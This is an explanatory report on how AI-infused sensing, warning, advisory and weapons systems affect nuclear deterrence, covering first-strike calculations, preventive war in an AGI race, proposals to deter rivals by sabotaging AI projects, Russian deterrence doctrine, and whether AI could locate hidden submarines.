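# How AI-infused weapons affect nuclear deterrence and the psychology of decisions between nuclear-armed states

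## Nuclear deterrence and the places where AI enters it

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a state from an action by the prospect of nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, and the United States and Russia owned about 83 per cent of those.

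Artificial intelligence (AI) enters nuclear deterrence through AI-infused weapons. The term covers weapons, and the sensing, warning, planning and command systems that support them, in which AI does part of the perceiving, advising or acting. Examples include a satellite whose software identifies ships and a program that estimates for a general how an enemy would respond to a strike. These systems carry no warheads but can still affect deterrence, because it depends on what leaders believe about their own forces, the enemy's forces and the enemy's intentions.

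### How deterrence is meant to work

According to deterrence theory, a government will hold back from attacking a nuclear-armed rival if it expects the rival to have enough weapons left to retaliate and believes the rival would use them. Strategists call the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage a second-strike capability. A threat's credibility is the degree to which its target believes the other side would carry it out. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first. This condition, called mutual assured destruction, can exist even if neither government bases its policy on it.

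States secure their second strike in different ways. Britain hides its nuclear weapons at sea on submarines, one of which is always on patrol, so an attacker who destroyed every base in the country would still face retaliation. It plans to add a small air-delivered role from the early 2030s, using F-35A aircraft from the United States. Russia has submarines and silos, and it also puts some of its Yars intercontinental missiles on trucks that can leave their garrisons and disperse. The United States has submarines, bombers, and Minuteman III missiles in silos whose locations its adversaries know. China has a much smaller force than Russia or the United States and has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 620 warheads, of which perhaps 34 at most are deployed and nearly all the others are in storage.

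All of these arrangements respond to the threat of counterforce, an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A state that could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons would have much less to fear from the rest, particularly if it had missile defences to intercept them. The rival, knowing this, would have a reason to launch early. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely.

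Missiles in silos can neither move nor hide, so a state that owns them may be tempted to launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead lands and destroys them. But if the evidence is wrong, as Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the supposed retaliation starts the war. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Lin notes that a state which scrapped its silo-based missiles would no longer need to launch them on warning, and he concludes more generally that nobody can judge the risk of AI in a command system without looking at the forces it commands. The same warning software is more dangerous when leaders must decide within minutes than when they can wait. China may be moving towards a force that requires such quick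 decisions. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China is also developing an early-warning system.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems between the sensors and the missiles that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into them.

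States differ in who can authorise nuclear use. In the United States, only the president can. In India, that power belongs to a Political Council under the prime minister. In China, it belongs to the Central Military Commission, whose orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, according to research cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

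Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because nuclear-armed states have fought, and sometimes lost to, opponents that had none. Many scholars attribute part of this restraint to the nuclear taboo, a norm against using nuclear weapons that they think restrains leaders even without fear of retaliation. Others attribute it mostly to prudence, such as a wish not to set a precedent. In either case, the restraint depends on people such as presidents and generals finding nuclear use unthinkable or unwise.

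### Sorting AI-infused weapons by what they do

Nuclear forces have depended on computers for decades, but most of those computers do not run AI in the current sense. In rule-based automation, a programmer writes the instructions, such as sounding an alarm when a radar return has a certain speed and heading. Anyone with the code can, in principle, trace how an input led to an output. In machine learning, engineers supply data instead, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the data. The trained system then applies those parameters to new cases.

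Lin stresses two consequences. First, people generally cannot work out from the parameters why the system gave a particular answer. Second, because the method is statistical, bad data produce bad answers, which users can recognise only if they have some independent truth to check against. That is hard to do for nuclear attack, since nobody has ever recorded a real nuclear missile strike.

A system can be sophisticated without being AI. The Minuteman III has an elaborate inertial navigation system, but Saalman notes that its makers did not program it to learn or adapt.

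It is more useful to sort these systems by function, beginning with those that find targets and either strike them or leave the strike to people. China equipped its Jilin-1 Earth-observation satellite with AI in 2022, and Saalman reports that it identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision. Precision normally means the share of flagged objects that the software labelled correctly. It doesn't measure how many objects the software missed, which matters more to an attacker hunting missiles. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses computer vision, in 2017. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) reports that in the 2026 war against Iran the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. These were conventional operations against a state without nuclear weapons, but a search for mobile missile launchers would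 pose a harder version of the same task, picking one kind of vehicle out of a great many images.

Other AI systems provide warnings and advice. The US Space-Based Infrared System uses satellites to detect heat from missile launches, but they also pick up many other heat sources. C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, reported in January 2024 that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false tracks, using features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. The software was meant for personnel who follow thousands of potential missile incidents each month. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports that there were then about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch, and that the company's algorithms cut false tracks by 80%, with operational use scheduled for 2025. If the cut applied evenly, operators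 would still have to dismiss about 240 false tracks for every real launch, so the software reduces the work of human analysts but does not come close to replacing them.

AI could help predict an adversary's decisions as well as sort signals. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese decision-making and use them to predict how Beijing would react to American strikes. His invented example of such a prediction, for a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island, gives four outcomes: a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent that China does nothing, 10 per cent that it destroys the Guam base with a nuclear weapon and 2 per cent that it hits Hawaii with one. He would have commanders treat the output as one input among others. He argues that nuclear strategy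 consists of predicting an adversary in unprecedented circumstances, so if a model predicts better than people do, refusing to use it would be irresponsible. The argument depends on the model's accuracy, which is very hard to demonstrate in the unprecedented circumstances that make its help attractive.

The remaining systems act without a human deciding at that moment. The oldest are rule-based. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, the Phalanx gun on US warships detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system extended automation to nuclear retaliation. It could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. Some newer systems use machine learning. In a dogfighting test in May 2024, AI flew the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for experiments, with US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard.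 It flew at more than 550 miles per hour and came within 1,000 feet of an F-16 with a human pilot.

These classes describe uses, and the same software can fall into more than one. A program that recognises missile launchers could give a state warning of an attack or help it plan one, and an outside observer would struggle to tell which.

### What outsiders know about AI in nuclear forces

All nine governments keep their NC3 highly secret. Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any specific nation used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They report a working assumption that it mainly supports predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of the forces, which they contrast with the high-risk areas of launch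 authority, targeting and crisis advice.

Evidence from the United States, the most open of the nine nuclear-armed states, is consistent with this. The Air Force wants a single AI interface to the maintenance records for its Minuteman III missiles, which are scattered across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (2026). Saalman describes the use of AI in modelling and surveillance of the warhead stockpile, and an agreement under which up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use OpenAI's models, partly for work on nuclear security. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for integrating AI across all military functions, as Machi reported in *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy*. But the defence analysts Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that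 the integration of AI into nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" in the department to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that progress continues, for example in the cybersecurity of NC3.

Isabelle Williams sounded more alarmed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (September 2026). She wrote that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, with uses including intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. That seems to contradict the SIPRI assumption. But she names no nuclear system that uses AI in these ways, and her examples are the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Her evidence better supports a forecast that AI will enter nuclear systems than a finding that it already has.

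Part of the disagreement is about which systems count as NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and had spoken of adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. He also said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. If NC3 includes the systems that warn of attack, then it already contains AI, or was due to by 2025, because machine learning filters the tracks from warning satellites. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss. Outsiders have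 not found evidence of AI near the launch decision itself, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to put it there.

On China, Saalman has to rely mostly on contracts, journals and press reports. These show AI in satellites and radars, and in research on predicting the path of hypersonic gliders. AI does not feature in Chinese discussion of the country's submarine-launched missiles. India's defence laboratory says it uses AI to streamline the production of missiles, including nuclear-capable ones. Indian officials otherwise discuss AI and nuclear weapons separately. A long 2022 defence ministry report on military AI did not contain the word "nuclear", and India's envoys have declined to discuss the connection.

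Less is known about AI in other nuclear arsenals. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, but it is not publicly known how far its navigation depends on machine learning. Britain has promised to keep humans in political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor denies such use. France, the United States and China have also pledged human control. Israel does not acknowledge having an arsenal, and Lin's conclusion that the specifics are unknown also covers Pakistan and North Korea.

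If nuclear uses of AI lag behind conventional ones, most of AI's effect on nuclear decisions will be indirect for now. Shanahan considers the integration of AI into systems adjacent to nuclear ones "all but certain", and he worries that leaders may not know it has happened. For instance, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's troop movements, and the summary might influence a briefing for the president that does not mention the model.

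### The setting in 2026

AI is arriving as the treaties that restrained nuclear forces are lapsing. New START, the last agreement limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the two governments' exchange of official deployment data ended with it. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July. SIPRI estimates that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also cites France's plan to enlarge its arsenal and the failure of the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to agree on a final document.

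President Trump has announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of US air and missile defences. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, signed 20 agreements with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 for interceptors in low orbit, with a demonstration due by 2028. It says the defences must integrate AI to cope with the speed and manoeuvrability of new missiles. An interceptor that has to catch a missile while its engines are still burning has a few minutes at most. Golden Dome may therefore be where AI that acts by itself comes closest to the nuclear balance.

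The analysis below addresses three questions about leaders. The first, about calculation, is whether AI changes what a leader can expect to gain or lose by striking first, waiting or making a threat. The second, about perceived intentions, is how a government interprets a rival's acquisition of these systems, since it has to guess what they are for and may guess wrong. The third, about judgement, is how well people weigh evidence and choose when a machine has supplied much of that evidence, they have little time, and they are prone to accept its output instead of checking it themselves (automation bias). AI could help in one of these areas and do harm in another. Better sensors, for example, might give one leader a truer picture of whether an attack is under way, but also persuade the rival leader that his missiles are no longer safe where they are.

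## When striking first looks rational

A leader who thinks a nuclear war is about to start anyway may prefer to strike first. This can be true even of a leader who considers any nuclear war a disaster, because destroying some of the enemy's weapons leaves the enemy fewer to retaliate with. Between 1958 and 1960, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, expressed this reasoning as a short calculation. AI could change the numbers in that calculation by improving a state's ability to find targets, or by leading its rival to believe that this ability had improved.

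### The first-strike threshold

Suppose a leader can either strike first or wait. If the leader strikes, the country suffers damage F from whatever retaliation the enemy can still deliver. Waiting leads to damage S if the enemy strikes first and to no loss if the enemy holds back, since the calculation values peace at zero. If the leader believes the enemy will strike with probability p, the expected loss from waiting is p × S. Striking is rational only when p × S exceeds F, which means p must be greater than F/S.

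If F is 90 and S is 100, the threshold is 0.9, so the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative, because nobody has measured such losses. If AI found enough of the enemy's launchers to cut F to 40, the threshold would drop to 0.4, and the leader could rationally strike even while thinking that the enemy would probably not attack. Whether AI could find that many launchers is a disputed technical question.

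The threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses, so it would still be 0.9 if both were ten times as large. In this calculation, the leader holds back because striking first saves so little.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), he complained that analysts judged a new weapon by one effect at a time when it usually had several. His example was a plan to put vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly deter a Soviet surprise attack, since the Soviet Union could destroy them without warning. But they would make an American first strike much more effective. That would lower the American threshold and also the Soviet one, because being struck first would now be worse for the Soviet Union.

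AI-infused weapons that help with counterforce have the same double effect. If they lower their owner's F from 90 to 40, they may also raise the S of a rival without them from 100 to 150, since the rival would lose more of its forces in an attack. The rival's F is still 90, so its threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and it too becomes readier to strike.

Missile defences can lower a country's threshold for striking first. Interceptors that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. If they cut S from 100 to 90 and F from 90 to 54, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even though the country would suffer less whether or not it struck first.

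AI could also raise thresholds. Ellsberg's remedy was to make a state's own forces harder to destroy without making them better at destroying the enemy's, for instance by replacing exposed missiles with submarines. Software that helped a submarine avoid detection, or helped a mobile launcher choose where to hide, would have the same effect. The enemy's F would rise towards its S, and once the two were equal, the enemy would gain nothing by striking first, even if it were certain of being attacked.

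All of these quantities are beliefs. If Chinese leaders came to think that American AI could find their launchers, they would raise their estimate of S. They would also raise p, because they would expect Washington to be readier to strike. Both would happen even if the AI found nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. It adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

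### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

So far p has been a fixed number, but each leader's p depends on what the other leader is thinking. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this problem in a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to.

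A lower threshold increases this kind of fear. If AI cuts one state's threshold from 0.9 to 0.4, its rival has reason to raise its own p, the probability it assigns to being attacked, because a smaller scare could now lead the first state to strike. The first state can foresee that and raise its p in turn. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both thresholds were low.

Schelling (1980) modelled whether the two fears would grow step by step and found that they did not. In the book's version of the argument, peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised minus 0.5, and a simultaneous attack zero. Each player also had some known chance of attacking when he should not, through madness or accident. A chance of 0.2 on each side made neither player more inclined to attack. But if the chance rose above 0.5 for either player, the other did better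 by attacking, the first could see this, and both attacked. The likelihood of war therefore either stayed at its base level or jumped to certainty.

In Schelling's game, the limit on base risk is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack. If AI raised that value from 0.5 to 0.7, the limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A base risk of 0.4, which both sides could have tolerated before, would then exceed the limit and lead them to war.

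Unlike real governments, the players in this game know each other's risks exactly. Schelling found that fear does compound gradually if people shoot from nervousness or rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget a state can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A state that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival sees the danger grow and does the same. Depending on the numbers, this process either stabilizes or keeps escalating.

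Even if the process settles, both sides end up worse off than if they had agreed to be less jumpy. Such an agreement would be hard to check, because how jumpy a state is depends largely on its instructions for interpreting the evidence, which outsiders cannot see. They could not see an alarm setting inside software either. AI that reduced both false alarms and missed attacks would often help, but Schelling warned that some improvements in warning technology could lead states to accept more false alarms.

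Use-or-lose pressure is a related problem. A leader whose missiles are about to be destroyed may want to fire them first, even with no hope of disarming the enemy. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Britain, which keeps a submarine on patrol, faces less of this pressure than a state that relies on silos. China apparently keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so it could not launch quickly today. Fear of AI-assisted targeting might instead lead it to load more warheads onto missiles in peacetime.

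Later theorists found the first-strike calculation too narrow. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remained completely stable even though the players had an advantage in striking first. He concluded that this advantage is only one of several interacting factors that determine stability. The simple calculation also includes only two options. A leader in a real crisis can also disperse forces, offer a concession or call the adversary, and any of these may reduce p.

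*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) raises a different objection. In its model, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduces the probability of conventional war, probably because leaders avoid border clashes that could turn nuclear. By this logic, AI that lowered the threshold for nuclear use might make wars rarer but each one more dangerous. If conventional wars became a tenth as common and each was ten times as likely to go nuclear, the total risk of nuclear war would not change. But leaders can be cautious only about dangers they know of, and states will keep their best targeting software secret, so a government might begin a limited war without realising how frightened its opponent was.

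### Preventive war and the commitment problem

Pre-emption responds to an attack that seems imminent, while preventive war responds to a shift in power that has not happened yet. A state that expects a rival's AI to be able to disarm it in two years may consider striking now, while it still can.

In this case, the state expects to lose something even if nobody attacks, so the calculation above can no longer give peace a value of zero. If that loss is L, the threshold becomes (F − L)/(S − L). With F at 90 and S at 100, the threshold is 0.8 when L is 50 and 0.5 when L is 80. If L is greater than F, striking is rational even when the leader sees no chance of an enemy attack. Ellsberg noted that nuclear weapons do not by themselves rule this out, and he cited his colleague Albert Wohlstetter's warning that peace could look very bad in abnormal conditions.

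War destroys things that both states want, but they may still fail to make a deal because the rival cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger. Theorists call this a commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon offered it as one explanation for war in a 1995 article, and two online essays, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* and *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, apply it to AI.

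Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won, so fighting now is worth 40 on average to each. One of them is about to acquire AI that would raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent. It could then get 70 by fighting, so its rival could expect a settlement of between 10 and 30. A permanent promise of 50 would satisfy the rival, but the stronger state would have no reason to keep it, so the rival does better by fighting now.

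Nuclear weapons change the answer by making war so destructive. If war did 60 worth of damage to each side instead of 10, fighting now would be worth minus 10, and the weaker state would do better to wait even if it ended up with nothing. The commitment problem can cause a war between nuclear-armed states only if one of them expects a future about as bad as nuclear retaliation.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is the development most often said to threaten such a future. Some writers expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. A state that is behind would have to attack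 while its rival's arsenal still worked, so its F would be as high as ever. A state that is ahead might have a low F, if its AI really could disarm the enemy, and would know that its lead might not last.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib accept that AGI could be decisive in conventional war and could tempt its owner to attack before rivals caught up. But they argue that the rivals' nuclear arsenals would still deter such an attack unless AGI could neutralize them.

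If AGI cannot neutralise nuclear arsenals, Goldstein and Salib say, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. It could win proxy wars, because nobody can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation over such limited stakes. If the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. If AGI does look able to neutralise arsenals, Goldstein and Salib expect states to take desperate measures to preserve theirs. A government might let more people authorise a launch, in case assassins killed the president, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically. Because missile defences cannot stop a bomb that is detonated where it is stored, a weak state might even hide a stockpile in a remote place and try to deter everyone with the threat of a nuclear winter.

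These measures would raise the attacker's F, perhaps from 40 back to 80, and so restore much of the old threshold. But they would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, which would give every other state a reason to raise its p. Nobody has the data to tell which effect would be larger. States could take these steps well before any AI was able to disarm them, because expecting that ability would be reason enough.

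Goldstein and Salib are themselves unsure that AGI could neutralise an arsenal. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon goes further, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A state might be unable to eliminate its rival's AI programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless.

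The first reason is weaker than it used to be. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government start a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. The third reason seems the strongest, but it too has limits, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status Washington and Beijing already dispute.

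### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

If a state fears a rival's AI, it could attack the AI instead of the rival's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state would make the bid.

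The sabotage could start small. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating steps, from cyberattacks to corrupting the AI models themselves to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. If the milder steps worked, a frightened government would have an alternative to both waiting and nuclear war. The threat of sabotage would also slow both sides down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three people who wrote the *Triple Risk* article, counts this as an advantage.

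But Rendall and colleagues also warn that if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks, a government that wanted to keep its threat credible might consider firing missiles at a data centre, which would risk nuclear escalation. They cite a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

MAIM's threat of sabotage is meant to make a rival stop or limit work it has already begun, while nuclear deterrence is meant to keep a rival from starting a war. This makes MAIM closer to compellence, the use of a threat to make an adversary do something or give something up. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence because the side making the threat usually has to act first. The trigger for sabotage is also less clear than a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable once it lands. A government would have to judge from intelligence reports whether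 a training run was a bid for dominance or a commercial product.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that a sabotage regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it effectively enough, and says states could improve both abilities. Seeing more would help a government avoid false alarms about an ordinary project. But if a rival really were pulling ahead, it would also give the government the evidence that Rendall and colleagues think most likely to provoke an attack.

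History offers limited guidance. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States considered acting against China's nuclear programme before China had the bomb. It held back, and China tested its first weapon in 1964. The episode shows that governments do think seriously about prevention but may decide against it when the target is much weaker than an AI superpower would be.

### Whether a bigger catastrophe is a better deterrent

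Nuclear deterrence relies on the prospect of disaster to restrain leaders. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that this prospect may not restrain anyone in a race to build AGI. Tan compares the two situations by asking how much a rational state must stand to gain before it will act first.

In the nuclear case, let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of the attempt, D the damage from nuclear war, and π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. Tan treats waiting as safe and gives it a value of zero, so striking is worthwhile when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 120. If D is 1,000, it must be worth more than 1,020. A first strike is less attractive when nuclear war would do more damage, or when the enemy's second-strike forces are more secure,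 because that lowers π.

In the AGI race, π becomes the chance that the new system is safe and D the damage if it is not. Tan assumes that this damage would fall on everyone, whoever built the system. The state that waits therefore faces the same expected disaster as the state that goes first, and D cancels out of the comparison. If the winner takes the whole prize, a state will go first when V is greater than I/π. With the same numbers, this threshold is 20 whether D is 100 or 1,000. Tan calls the range of V between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because a state that deploys its AGI there expects a net loss but fears that waiting would be worse. The region widens as D increases.

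The contrast is less sharp than it looks. In Tan's comparison, D restrains the nuclear attacker because waiting is assumed to be safe, but in a severe crisis it may not be. As p approaches 1, waiting also leads to nuclear war, so much of the damage occurs whether or not one strikes first, and it cancels here too. That leaves the difference between striking first and being struck first, which was the subject of Ellsberg's calculation. The restraint depends on the belief that peace will last if one waits, and the fears Schelling described undermine that belief.

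Tan's result for AGI also depends on the loser keeping nothing. In his general formula, the threshold rises with the share of the prize the loser keeps. If the loser kept 40 per cent, the threshold would rise fivefold, to 100 in this example. A state whose submarines still deterred invasion would keep its independence and probably much more. Tan assumes that AGI would leave the loser no credible second strike, which Goldstein and Salib consider unsettled. *Nuclear fallacy*, a short policy version of his argument from the Lowy Institute, calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition", but surviving arsenals would still limit what the winner could take.

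The model also leaves little room for both states to wait. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments do in fact still believe their rivals might stop.

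### States that calculate differently

Everything so far assumes that rival leaders make the same kind of calculation. Individuals depart from it in well-known ways, but states may also differ in what they think deterrence is. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues this about Russia, drawing on its official doctrine, its leaders' statements and other scholars' work.

The Russian term for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence mostly threatens a response, while *sderzhivanie* can include acting first to limit what an adversary can do. It continues in peace and war, and combines nuclear weapons with conventional missiles, information operations and diplomacy. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

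The first-strike calculation can account for some of this. A Russian leader may still compare F with S, but will send different signals while doing so. Suppose Moscow disperses missiles early in a crisis to restrain NATO. A Western government that expects deterrence to consist of threats and waiting may take the dispersal as preparation for an attack and raise its p from 0.2 to 0.5. That is still well below a threshold of 0.9, but if AI has lowered the threshold to 0.4, the misreading could start a war. Deliberate ambiguity carries a similar risk, because it may lead an adversary to expect the worst instead of making it more careful.

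Zatsepina worries that AI would build such misreadings into the advice leaders receive. Analysts already tend to "mirror-image", or assume that an adversary thinks as they do. A program trained on Western ideas of deterrence could repeat the mistake faster and without showing its reasoning. Russian experts have shown interest in similar tools. In 2021, a group from a Defence Ministry research centre called for AI to analyse the changing military situation in support of decisions about strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final choice.

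Russian military thought includes the concept of "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that the opponent freely chooses what Russia wants. This depends on knowing how the opponent processes information. If a Western government relied on a program to estimate Russian intentions, and Moscow learned how the program worked, it could arrange its troop movements to produce the estimate it wanted. But in trying to frighten the West into a concession, Moscow might push the estimate past the threshold at which striking first looks rational to the West.

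Zatsepina presents her argument as conceptual and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Leaders may also not follow doctrine in a crisis. But her evidence does show that Russian and Western governments use "deterrence" to mean different things, which casts doubt on any model that gives both sides the same motives.

The evidence that AI would make the problem worse is weaker. Zatsepina concedes that AI could in theory help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, but argues that its stabilising uses depend on transparency, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. Shared systems do need those conditions, but a government could, without Russia's cooperation, train a program on Russian military writing to challenge its own analysts' assumptions. It would struggle to know whether the program was right, because Russia has never used a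 nuclear weapon in war and its leaders try to keep their thresholds unclear.

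## Whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

If a first strike left the enemy almost nothing to retaliate with, little would deter a state from launching one. Some analysts think AI will make such disarming strikes possible. Their argument has five premises: AI can locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers; the attacker can hit them all at nearly the same time, along with silos and air bases; missile defences or attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can prevent retaliation with whatever survives; the victim cannot adapt in time; and a leader would trust the expected result enough to act.

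*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the cost of attacking nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country that has it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, disagreed in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think deterrence will probably survive, because the attacker has to get everything right and the victim can often foil the attack cheaply. They say a very sudden leap in AI could change that conclusion.

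### Finding submarines

Seawater is nearly opaque to radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. It works even against a silent submarine, but an enemy can usually detect the pulse and locate the searcher from much farther away than the sonar can find a submarine.

AI could help find hidden nuclear forces by combining many weak signals, a technique called sensor fusion. A faint noise on one underwater microphone means little by itself. If a magnetic detector on an underwater drone also finds a disturbance in the same place, and a radar satellite finds a possible wake on the surface above, software that compares all three might indicate that a submarine is there.

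The United States has tracked an enemy's missile submarines before. In the late 1960s and 1970s, many Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of American targets, and a network of underwater microphones detected them. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that in the mid-1980s "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. He adds that the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike.

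Submarines have since become so quiet that a British and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. There are also fewer submarines to hunt them. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). Stefanick expects Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

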